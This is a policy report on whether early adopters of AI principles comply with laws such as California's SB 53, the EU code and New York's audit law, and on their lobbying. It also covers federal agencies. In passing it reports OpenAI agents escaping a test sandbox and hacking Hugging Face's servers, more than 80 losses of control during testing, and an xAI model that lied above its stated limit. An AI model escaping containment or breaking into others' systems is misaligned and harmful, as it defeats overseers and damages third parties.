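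These are a watchdog's allegations and a company's replies, not findings by a court or regulator. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A court would have to decide how to read an ambiguous framework. In contract disputes, judges often interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it, but a safety framework isn't a contract, and a judge might care more about whether OpenAI's reading was reasonable. The decision would matter to every developer, because companies would have a reason to write ambiguous frameworks if they could later interpret them in their own favor.

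Fortune (2026) reported that experts raised the matter again in July, questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards for large-scale internal use.

### The missing risk tiers for Astra

The Midas Project's second set of allegations concerned a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote with SB 53 and the EU's rules in mind and published in May 2026. It says the company will assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, the model gets a tier from one to three, and the tier determines which precautions the company takes.

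OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them, according to Nolan and Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The older framework partly overlaps with the newer document. Under the older framework, OpenAI placed Astra in its highest category for cybersecurity.

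That answer works better for some risks than for others. If OpenAI tested Astra thoroughly for cyberattacks and reported the results under one heading instead of another, the public lost little. But as the Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI had no equivalent result to publish on that risk.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. That would be less serious than skipping the assessments, but it might still not satisfy SB 53, which requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with the results. Outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI skipped the assessments or assigned the tiers and didn't publish them.

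The September allegation depends less on interpretation than the February one, in which the two sides disagreed about what a sentence meant. Anyone could check OpenAI's safety reports and see that the tiers were missing. The remaining legal question is whether their absence violates SB 53.

### A separate document for the law

OpenAI now has a newer framework for its legal duties alongside its Preparedness Framework, which it says includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic made a similar split shortly before SB 53 took effect. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and kept its older, more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

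The split weakens the idea that early adopters bind themselves to a higher legal standard. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Midas Project article, Gallagher calls Anthropic's legal framework significantly thinner than its voluntary one because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding precautions to them. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its voluntary promise to pause. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably still find that the company complied with its legal framework, because the framework was designed to be easy to follow.

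A more sympathetic explanation is that lawyers accept ambitious goals more readily in a document that can't lead to a fine. If everything a company wrote about safety became enforceable, it might stop writing about anything it wasn't sure it could achieve. Having two documents lets the company keep its ambitious goals public, so employees and journalists can still cite them.

Fixed limits can also affect a company's judgment of its own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said the older version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a costly slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But a legally binding policy would probably create more pressure than a voluntary one, at least while the company both writes the threshold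 and decides whether a model has crossed it.

A company might comply fully with its legal framework while abandoning most of its voluntary one, so anyone studying early adopters now has to check both.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. California took OpenAI to court that November, mainly under laws much older than SB 53, the state's first AI safety law. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

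Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) cites the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a statute that allows the state to act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers the community at large. That page does not cite SB 53.

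The unfair competition claim matters most for AI principles because it concerns what OpenAI told the public. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

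In its nuisance claim, the state argues that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards endangers the public. This claim doesn't depend on any promise, so a company that had published nothing about safety could face it too. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

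OpenAI told Boone that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It said that since the attack it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state disputes that OpenAI has been open, alleging that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

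If the state wins on the misleading statements, a voluntary promise could carry legal risk even where no law requires a framework. A company that says "we test our models in secure environments" can be sued if it doesn't. This could make early statements more informative, since companies would have a reason not to make promises they know they can't keep. Careful companies could also decide to say less, because a company that says nothing has made no claim to disprove.

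Two days after the suit, California published recommendations for strengthening its own law in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Under these recommendations, the state would set minimum standards instead of leaving them to companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and expand incident reporting. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI that designs its own successors. OpenAI itself had asked California in August to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

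Some of these ideas appeared in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut models down, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The state has been enforcing companies' own promises for less than a year, and the new recommendations would have it write some of those promises itself. The legislature could still reject the recommendations.

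### Who signed the European code

The EU's AI Act sets duties in law and lets companies choose how to show that they meet them. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

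In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies have the same legal duties whether or not they sign, but those that sign can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while the others have to do so in some other way.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

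Signing is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. Signatories had to do much of the work anyway to comply with the Act, and signing gave them a clearer way to comply. The Commission also said that companies that didn't sign might receive more requests for information. A company could therefore have signed out of sincerity or only to have an easier relationship with regulators. Meta's refusal shows that it disliked the code, but doesn't show that it has broken the law. Lighter treatment of signatories could also distort later compliance records, as it may have done in the 33/50 program for toxic chemicals.

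The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. Four months is a short time for this process, so the absence of a fine for any particular company would be very weak evidence about whether it has complied. Models already on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

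In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which were due to start in August 2026. They would instead apply no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and no later than August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal did not change the August 2026 date for enforcement against general-purpose models.

The proposed delay illustrates a risk of preparing early. A company that had spent heavily to be ready for August 2026 would have done so more than a year before it needed to, while a competitor that waited would have saved money. If delays like this become common, companies may reasonably conclude that they are better off waiting.

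### Ordinary employers in New York City

Frontier developers are unusual in having famous products and large policy teams, but New York City's Local Law 144 covers ordinary employers. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or employees for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

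Lucas Wright and colleagues tested how this worked in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 student investigators look through the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every 20 employers, and 13 notices to candidates.

Many of the other 373 employers may not have been breaking the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer might have posted nothing because it used no such tool, because it believed its managers still made the real decisions, or because it was ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance."

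Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly. An employer that publishes an audit showing its software selects fewer women than men gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Fines start at $500 and go up to $1,500 for later violations, and probably worry a large company less than a lawsuit would.

The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. The department also relied largely on complaints, which applicants are unlikely to make if they don't know that software rejected them. It received only two in about two years.

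Neither study recorded which employers had AI principles, so we can't tell from them whether early adopters complied better. But they do show that a compliance record can be badly misleading. A researcher using the city's own review would have concluded that 31 of the 32 companies were compliant, leaving almost no difference for principles to explain. The comptroller's figures might have varied enough for a comparison.

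SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it applies to a few large companies, and its revenue and computing thresholds make it easier to tell which ones. But under both laws, an outsider needs information held by the company to challenge its decision about whether a rule or safeguard applies. In New York, employers decide whether the rule applies to their software, and in California, OpenAI decided whether its own safeguard applied to its model.

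### Why the frontier companies can't settle the question

The table lists seven frontier developers in the order they published their first safety frameworks. The last column shows disputes that the Midas Project or the state of California has raised about the developers' promises.

| Developer | First framework | EU code | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Signed in full | Wrote a thinner framework for SB 53 and dropped its voluntary promise to pause |
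| OpenAI | December 2023 | Signed in full | Alleged breaches over GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and Astra, and the state's suit |
| Google | May 2024 | Signed in full | Allegedly released a much more capable "Deep Think" mode without publishing a new risk evaluation |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Signed in full | None in Gallagher's article |
| Meta | February 2025 | Did not sign | None in Gallagher's article |
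| Microsoft | February 2025 | Signed in full | None in Gallagher's article |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | Signed the safety and security chapter only | Released a model that exceeded its limit on lying |

In the table, all three developers that had frameworks by the end of 2024 have faced a dispute, compared with one of the four later ones. With only seven companies, this could easily be a coincidence, so it doesn't show that early adopters behave worse. If the four companies with disputes had been picked at random from the seven, all three early adopters would have been among them about 11% of the time.

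The disputes also differ too much to count equally. Anthropic's critics object to the content of its frameworks, and writing a thin framework isn't a breach of one. Google's case depends on whether its February 2026 update amounted to a new model. Google had promised to evaluate updates that brought a material increase in performance, and this one scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, Google first said its evaluations of the older model applied, then said it had done additional ones.

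The xAI case predates SB 53. In August 2025, the company promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9% on that test, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding. Anyone could see that the score was over the limit because xAI had published an exact number.

Watchdogs pay most attention to the companies that give them the most to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published long, fairly specific frameworks and release many of the most capable models, so critics have more promises to test and more chances to test them. Amazon and Microsoft may have had no disputes because they behaved better, or because fewer people read their documents. The Midas Project also campaigns for stricter rules, and its article covered companies whose conduct supported its case.

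There is also almost no comparison group, because every company in the table published a framework before SB 53 took effect, and the law now requires every large developer to have one.

Independent checks would make scrutiny more even. In 2026 California passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for outside organizations to assess AI models for safety. If these organizations checked every large developer on the same duties each year, researchers could compare Amazon's record with OpenAI's without relying on which company had attracted critics. They would still have only a handful of companies to study, but they could follow each one over several years and see whether it complied less well after weakening its voluntary framework.

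## What lobbying records show about early adopters

Early adopters' compliance with a law is weak evidence about their principles if the companies helped weaken that law before it passed. To check this, researchers need to know what each company asked legislators for, which official US lobbying records seldom include.

### What federal filings leave out

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organizations that lobby Congress to report which lobbyists they used, which subjects the lobbyists raised and how much they were paid, but not what the organizations wanted. Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant* cites a filing from the last quarter of 2024, when Microsoft paid $60,000 to a Washington firm whose three lobbyists discussed AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and several other subjects. The filing doesn't show how much of the money was for work on AI, whom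 the lobbyists met, or whether they supported or opposed any AI bill.

Keyword searches of the filings also easily pick up unrelated material. "Safety" can refer to protecting children from harmful content or to keeping AI systems under control, and a technology company might lobby on both. When Hillier searched for filings on federal preemption of state AI laws, nearly all the results from before mid-2025 concerned financial institutions.

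The filings are more useful for measuring how many people lobby on AI. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists in 2025, or 26%, had worked on AI at least once, up from 11% in 2022. Over the same three years, the number of organizations lobbying on AI more than tripled, to over 1,000. The lobbyist count also includes lobbying on data centers and autonomous vehicles, although 90% of the lobbyists had mentioned AI itself. It doesn't measure effort, since a lobbyist who raised AI once counts the same as one who worked on it all year.

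Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbyist hiring, but Tanglis and O'Grady's data can't show that the surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", as they write. Some companies lobby for regulation, and Congress fails to pass many bills for other reasons.

### Where the developers stood on four laws

Researchers have to rely on letters, testimony and leaked documents to find out which side a company took. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on AI, summarized what it could find about seven developers. The table combines its findings on five of them with later statements by OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 1047 is the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the RAISE Act is New York's measure on the safety of advanced models. A dash means the institute listed no position or finished its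 summary too early to cover the bill.

| Developer | First principles or framework | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Charter in April 2018, framework in December 2023 | Opposed | Asked in 2025 for other ways to comply, and in 2026 for a stricter law | – | Sought lighter duties for general-purpose models |
| Google | Principles in June 2018, framework in May 2024 | Opposed | – | Trade groups with ties to Google opposed it | Sought lighter duties for general-purpose models |
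| Meta | Principles in 2021, framework in February 2025 | Opposed | – | Trade groups with ties to Meta opposed it | Sought lighter duties and an exemption for open-source models |
| Anthropic | Framework in September 2023 | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Supported | – | – |
| xAI | Draft framework in February 2025 | Its chief executive, Elon Musk, supported it | – | – | – |

The dashes are weak evidence that a company stayed out of a debate. The institute relied heavily on news reports, and many of its web links carry a tag showing they came from ChatGPT, so its search may have missed things. The institute also left out Microsoft and Amazon, which hired 63 and 48 AI lobbyists in 2025, compared with Google's 45.

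With five companies and no consistent pattern, the table can't show that early adoption predicts either support for SB 1047 or opposition to it. The pattern depends on which document makes a company an early adopter. OpenAI and Google had published principles by 2018, and both opposed the bill. Anthropic, which published its safety framework before any of the others, ended up supporting it. Musk also supported it, when xAI had no framework.

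The companies' arguments are more informative than whether they supported or opposed legislation. Google told EU officials that the strictest duties should apply further down the value chain. This would have moved much of the cost of compliance from Google to the customers that use its models. OpenAI similarly argued that a model like GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless somebody adapted it for a specific use. On SB 1047, OpenAI objected to outside evaluations and incident reporting, and warned that the bill might drive advanced research abroad.

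In 2025 Google, Meta and OpenAI all supported federal preemption of state AI laws, saying that different rules in each state would be hard to follow. This is a reasonable complaint, but there was no national safety law at the time to replace the state ones. Anthropic opposed preemption and lobbied against a federal bill that included it.

### Trade groups and political committees

Google's and Meta's opposition to the RAISE Act is harder to establish because it came through other organizations. Tech:NYC, a trade group that Meta co-founded, warned that the bill could restrict innovation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which counts Meta among its members, urged New York's governor to veto it.

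A trade group's letter is weaker evidence of a company's position than the company's own letter. A company may belong to the group for its work on taxes or trade and have no strong view on the AI bill. Or it may have asked the group to oppose the bill so that its own name would not appear. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart unless a member publicly disagrees with the group. Favotto and Kollman's *Mixing business with politics* mentions the oil company Shell, which announced that it was leaving a trade association because the two disagreed on climate change.

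Companies and executives also pay for political committees. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes a new committee formed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". This account seems to merge separate efforts, since Meta set up its own committees. Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

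Donations are a poor guide to a donor's position on a particular law. Birhane and colleagues report that Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Musk had endorsed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Trump later signed an order meant to stop states from regulating AI. Musk presumably had other reasons for the donation. An executive's personal donations also may not reflect company policy.

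### OpenAI's change of position on SB 53

News reports describe OpenAI as having opposed SB 53 in 2025, but its letter to Governor Newsom that August did not mention SB 53 or say that OpenAI opposed any bill. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, asked California to consider developers compliant with its requirements once they had signed a similar framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code and had already agreed to let a federal center evaluate its models.

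Under the proposal, signing the EU code would have been enough for a developer to count as compliant in California. If the developer then skipped a test it had promised to run, California might still have had to treat it as compliant and leave any penalty to the EU. SB 53 lets the state act when a developer breaks its own framework. Lehane's request therefore fits the preemption motive. He also offered to consider being the first to sign a "California Approach" based on the existing frameworks.

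Lehane also had better arguments, which didn't depend on self-interest. Companies would otherwise have to document similar tests for several governments, and some tests require national security expertise that a state doesn't have. He also asked California to exempt smaller developers, which would have helped some of OpenAI's competitors.

Newsom signed SB 53 that September, after legislators had softened the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators dropped safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. So many companies had an interest in the bill that it is hard to attribute any one change to OpenAI.

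In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which exposed the limits of California's AI law. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running at the time.

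On August 21, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by amending SB 53 to require that developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

OpenAI's request narrowly defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, which closely describes the Hugging Face attack. KQED reports that another OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Under OpenAI's definition, a developer might not have to treat such an escape as a serious incident, because the model didn't break into anyone else's systems.

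### A lesson learned or a barrier to rivals

The simplest explanation for the change is that OpenAI learned from an accident. Its models had done something serious, and the company discovered that the law didn't cover it. CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* reported that OpenAI wrote that policymakers should be able to "incorporate lessons from real-world events into stronger safeguards". The company also said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

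A less flattering explanation is that those costs would fall more heavily on competitors. OpenAI says it has already expanded its monitoring of models during training and evaluation, so a law requiring this would cost it less than it would cost a company that had yet to start. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expense could protect established companies from newer ones. He also thought the safeguards might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between the two.

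SB 53's revenue threshold already exempts small competitors from its main duties, and legislators could grant OpenAI's request without changing that. This weakens the idea that OpenAI wanted to hold small competitors back. Unless legislators lowered the threshold, the new costs would fall mostly on companies like Google and Meta, which can afford them. OpenAI might still gain some time while those companies caught up.

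OpenAI also had legal reasons to look cooperative, because the attorney general's formal investigation began the same month. A company under investigation benefits from asking for stricter rules even if those rules don't hurt its rivals.

The timing complicates all of these explanations. *OpenAI Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a news digest from May, reports that Lehane had endorsed an Illinois bill requiring outside audits of leading developers. If so, OpenAI was already changing its approach two months before the attack and accepting a kind of scrutiny it had resisted in 2024. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), a letter sent to Newsom a week after its request on SB 53, supports a bill on children's use of companion chatbots. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) also describes a wider change in how the company deals with state laws. OpenAI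 may have concluded that states would regulate AI anyway and that it would get more by negotiating.

OpenAI's position on three further questions would help to separate these explanations:

- **Outside checks.** California's November recommendations include independent testing and emergency shutdowns. A company that had learned a lesson about its own safeguards should be willing to accept checks it doesn't control. A company seeking an advantage would prefer duties it already meets.
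- **The revenue threshold.** If OpenAI asked the state to apply the new duties to smaller developers, that would support the idea that it wants a barrier, especially as it argued for exempting them in 2025.
- **Federal preemption.** Asking for a stronger state law costs a company little if it is also asking Congress to override state laws. OpenAI says it still wants a "common framework", so the details of any federal bill it supports matter a great deal.

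It would also help to see whether OpenAI keeps asking for stricter rules once the state's lawsuit is over.

### Anthropic's support for regulation

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed it, although it said it would have preferred a federal standard. It is the clearest contrast with OpenAI, which did not support the bill that year. Both companies had published safety frameworks in 2023 and already did much of what the bill required, so having a framework was not enough to make a company support the law.

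Anthropic's earlier conduct was more mixed. In 2024 it objected to SB 1047, and legislators softened important parts of the bill in response. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". A researcher could accurately record this as either support for regulation or successful lobbying to weaken it.

Anthropic's motives are no easier to identify than OpenAI's. Its leaders have long said they worry about the technology, and opposing federal preemption put the company at odds with its largest competitors. But it also stood to gain from a law that required rivals to do what Anthropic was already doing. SB 53 is a poor test of these motives because it required little of Anthropic, particularly after the company wrote a thinner framework to comply with it.

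### Whether companies lobby for what they say they value

Research on subjects other than AI suggests that a company's public values are a poor guide to its lobbying. The best evidence comes from Colorado, Iowa, Nebraska, New Jersey and Wisconsin, which require organizations to declare whether they support or oppose each bill they lobby on. *Walking the CSR Talk in Politics*, by He, Henisz and colleagues, uses the declarations of 238 large firms from 2015 to 2020. It compares how much of each firm's annual report was about environmental or social issues with whether the firm supported those causes in the five legislatures.

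Firms that wrote more about the environment were generally no more likely to support environmental causes, and the same was true of social issues. Many firms had declared themselves "undecided", which lobbyists told He and colleagues usually meant mild opposition. When the researchers counted "undecided" as mild opposition, firms that wrote more about social issues declared support for social causes less often.

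The match was better at firms whose boards had formal responsibility for overseeing political activity. This may be because directors notice when lobbyists contradict the annual report. Well-run firms might also be more likely both to give their boards this responsibility and to be consistent.

He and colleagues controlled for firm size and mainly compared each firm with itself in other years, so permanent differences between firms can't explain the result. But this approach also can't show whether firms that have always talked a lot about their values lobby differently from firms that never do, which is closer to the question about early adopters. The researchers also classified bills roughly, counting a renewable energy bill as good for the environment if its sponsors were liberal.

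Favotto and Kollman's study helps explain the mismatch. They analyzed social responsibility reports from the 50 largest companies in each of Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and interviewed 25 of the managers responsible. Only two of the 34 companies that published such reports in the late 1990s mentioned lobbying. By 2012–2013 the share was 42%, but on average these companies stated their position on fewer than one issue each. They almost never stated a position when trying to block a bill.

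The managers who wrote the reports often had little to do with their companies' lobbyists, and two had almost no contact with the lobbying department. A company can therefore contradict its own values without anyone planning it, which is another form of decoupling. One manager said it would be "catastrophic" for a company's reputation if people caught it lobbying against its own commitments. Another, whose company had supported some climate policies, said nobody could expect it to "trash our business" by supporting them all.

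Favotto and Kollman also found that companies that had published reports early were more likely to disclose their lobbying later. This is one of the few results that favor early adopters, but the study couldn't test whether companies lobbied for what they had promised.

The closest evidence on AI comes from Birhane and colleagues, who listed 27 ways companies gain influence over regulation, including lobbying, hiring former officials, paying for research and ethics washing. They found 249 examples in 100 news articles. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation.

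The list is useful for knowing what to look for, but the counts depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that the researchers' colleagues had collected, and in 3% of the 75 that the researchers sampled from Reuters. Two people read each article, and in 35 of the 100 cases they initially had no finding in common. The researchers say they were not measuring how far companies control regulation. Their definition of lobbying covers any attempt to influence a decision, so a company that asked for a stricter law would also count.

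### Do early adopters only lobby better?

A cynical view of AI principles is that they only make companies better at lobbying. On this view, a company that publishes principles looks responsible, so officials invite it to help write the rules. Raw lobbying figures could easily seem to support this even if it were false, because large companies are more likely both to publish principles and to employ lobbyists.

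A fair comparison of lobbying by early adopters and other firms has to hold firm size constant. Suppose there are 50 large firms with 30 lobbyists each and 50 small firms with five each. If 40 of the large firms and 10 of the small ones adopted principles early, the early adopters would average 25 lobbyists and the other firms 10. Yet among firms of the same size, early adopters would have as many lobbyists as the others.

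No published study appears to have used lobbying records to examine early adopters of AI principles. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest equivalent. It covers the public positions of 836 large companies on nine contested issues, such as climate change and abortion. Companies with more than 100,000 employees took almost ten times as many positions as those with fewer than 10,000. After adjustment for size and industry, companies that spent 10% more on lobbying took only 0.7% more positions but gave 3.1% more in political donations, so lobbying was much more closely linked to donating than to speaking out.

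If AI principles resemble these public positions, most of the apparent link between publishing principles and lobbying would disappear once researchers accounted for company size. But the two may differ, because AI principles concern the products that an AI law would regulate, while climate change and abortion have little to do with many of these companies' main business. Companies therefore have more reason to coordinate their AI principles with their lobbying.

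Public Citizen's figures for 2025 show no obvious tendency for early adopters to lobby more. Among companies that published principles by 2020, Microsoft hired 63 AI lobbyists, Google 45, Samsung 37 and SAP 32. Meta and Amazon, whose principles the World Benchmarking Alliance dates to 2021 and 2023, hired 55 and 48. All six are very large companies from a list of those that hired the most lobbyists, so they don't represent early and late adopters in general. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to publish safety frameworks, but neither is on the list, which stops at companies with 28 lobbyists.

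The number of lobbyists a company has also doesn't show whether it gets better results. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it. But all three sought lighter duties for general-purpose models in the EU, and the final AI Act still imposed duties on providers of those models. To show that early adopters lobby more effectively, a researcher would have to compare what each company asked for with what it got, and do the same for late adopters of similar size.

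Researchers could start with the five states that record lobbying positions. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, so its records should show which companies supported or opposed the bill. Researchers could match those positions with the adoption dates that the World Benchmarking Alliance has collected for 71 companies, and compare companies with similar revenue. They would need to decide in advance how to treat companies that declared themselves "undecided", because He and colleagues' results on social issues changed when the study counted those companies as opponents.

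## Whether public agencies follow their own AI principles

Government agencies also publish AI principles, but for different reasons than companies do. Agencies have no profits for an AI law to threaten and no customers to lose to less careful rivals, so preempting regulation and raising rivals' costs explain little. Legitimacy still matters, because agencies use AI in decisions about people who can't choose another provider. Some governments also wanted international standing and said so in their strategies.

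An agency that publishes principles early can also influence the rules that will later bind it. *Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles* (Weichert, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2019 plan from the US standards agency, in which the agency wrote that "standards flow from principles". An agency that already has principles has a better chance of seeing its own wording in the standards. The Department of Defense had a further motive, since according to GAO it expected its Responsible AI program to overcome hesitancy about the technology and so speed up its use.

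Governments write both the principles and the later rules. The White House can turn a principle into an order to every agency, and the next president can withdraw it. Most US civilian agencies got their principles this way, so carrying them out means complying with an order. The Defense Department adopted its own principles in February 2020, and its record is closer to that of a company following through on principles it set for itself.

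### The 2020 order

President Trump issued Executive Order 13960 in December 2020, after losing that year's election. It gave civilian agencies nine principles. Their AI had to be lawful; performance-driven; accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient; understandable; responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; transparent; and accountable. The order exempted the military, the intelligence agencies and independent regulators.

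The order also required each agency to publish an inventory of its AI uses every year, with the first due by March 2022. Outsiders could check whether an agency had done this, whereas it would be hard to prove that its AI wasn't "understandable". Each agency also had to identify any uses that conflicted with the principles and plan how to fix them.

### What agencies had done by late 2022

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) split the 2020 order, a 2019 order on American leadership in AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020 into 45 requirements. In October and November 2022, they searched for public evidence that the government had met each one. Where a requirement was ambiguous, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

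| Law | Requirements | Confirmed as done | Unclear | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 leadership order | 23 | 9 (39%) | 13 (57%) | 1 (4%) |
| Executive Order 13960 | 16 | 2 (13%) | 12 (75%) | 2 (13%) |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 (17%) | 1 (17%) | 4 (67%) |
| Total | 45 | 12 (27%) | 26 (58%) | 7 (16%) |

The counts in the table follow from the paper's percentages. (The paper's text gives 11 confirmed requirements, but only 12 fits its percentages and the total of 45. Its own table also seems to have two headings swapped.)

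Agencies in the large "unclear" group may have done work without announcing it, so the true share could lie anywhere between 27% and 84%.

The inventory results are more precise, because an inventory that nobody can find fails its purpose. Lawrence and colleagues looked for an inventory from every agency the order might cover, counting the parts of a department separately.

| Group | Agencies | No published inventory |
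|---|---|---|
| All agencies the order might cover | 220 | 168 (76%) |
| Agencies with more than 400 employees | 125 | 78 (62%) |
| Agencies already known to use AI | 49 | 23 (47%) |

The last group matters most because an earlier study had identified AI uses at all 49 of its agencies, so they had something to list. Nearly half of them still had no inventory.

Some of the published inventories had obvious gaps. Customs and Border Protection left out the facial recognition system it uses to identify travelers, although it had published six privacy assessments of the system and built a public website about it. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported no relevant AI uses, but the earlier study had found at least one.

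The 2019 order also required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for how they would approach regulating AI. Eighteen months after the deadline, only five of the 41 agencies that Lawrence and colleagues examined had published one. One of the five, the Department of Energy, had written "None" in every section.

### Clearer instructions in 2024

In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued binding instructions to agencies on their use of AI, under an order by President Biden. Each agency had to name a chief AI officer within 60 days and, by late September, publish either a compliance plan or a statement that it used no AI covered by the instructions. The 24 major agencies covered by a 1990 financial management law also had to set up AI governance boards.

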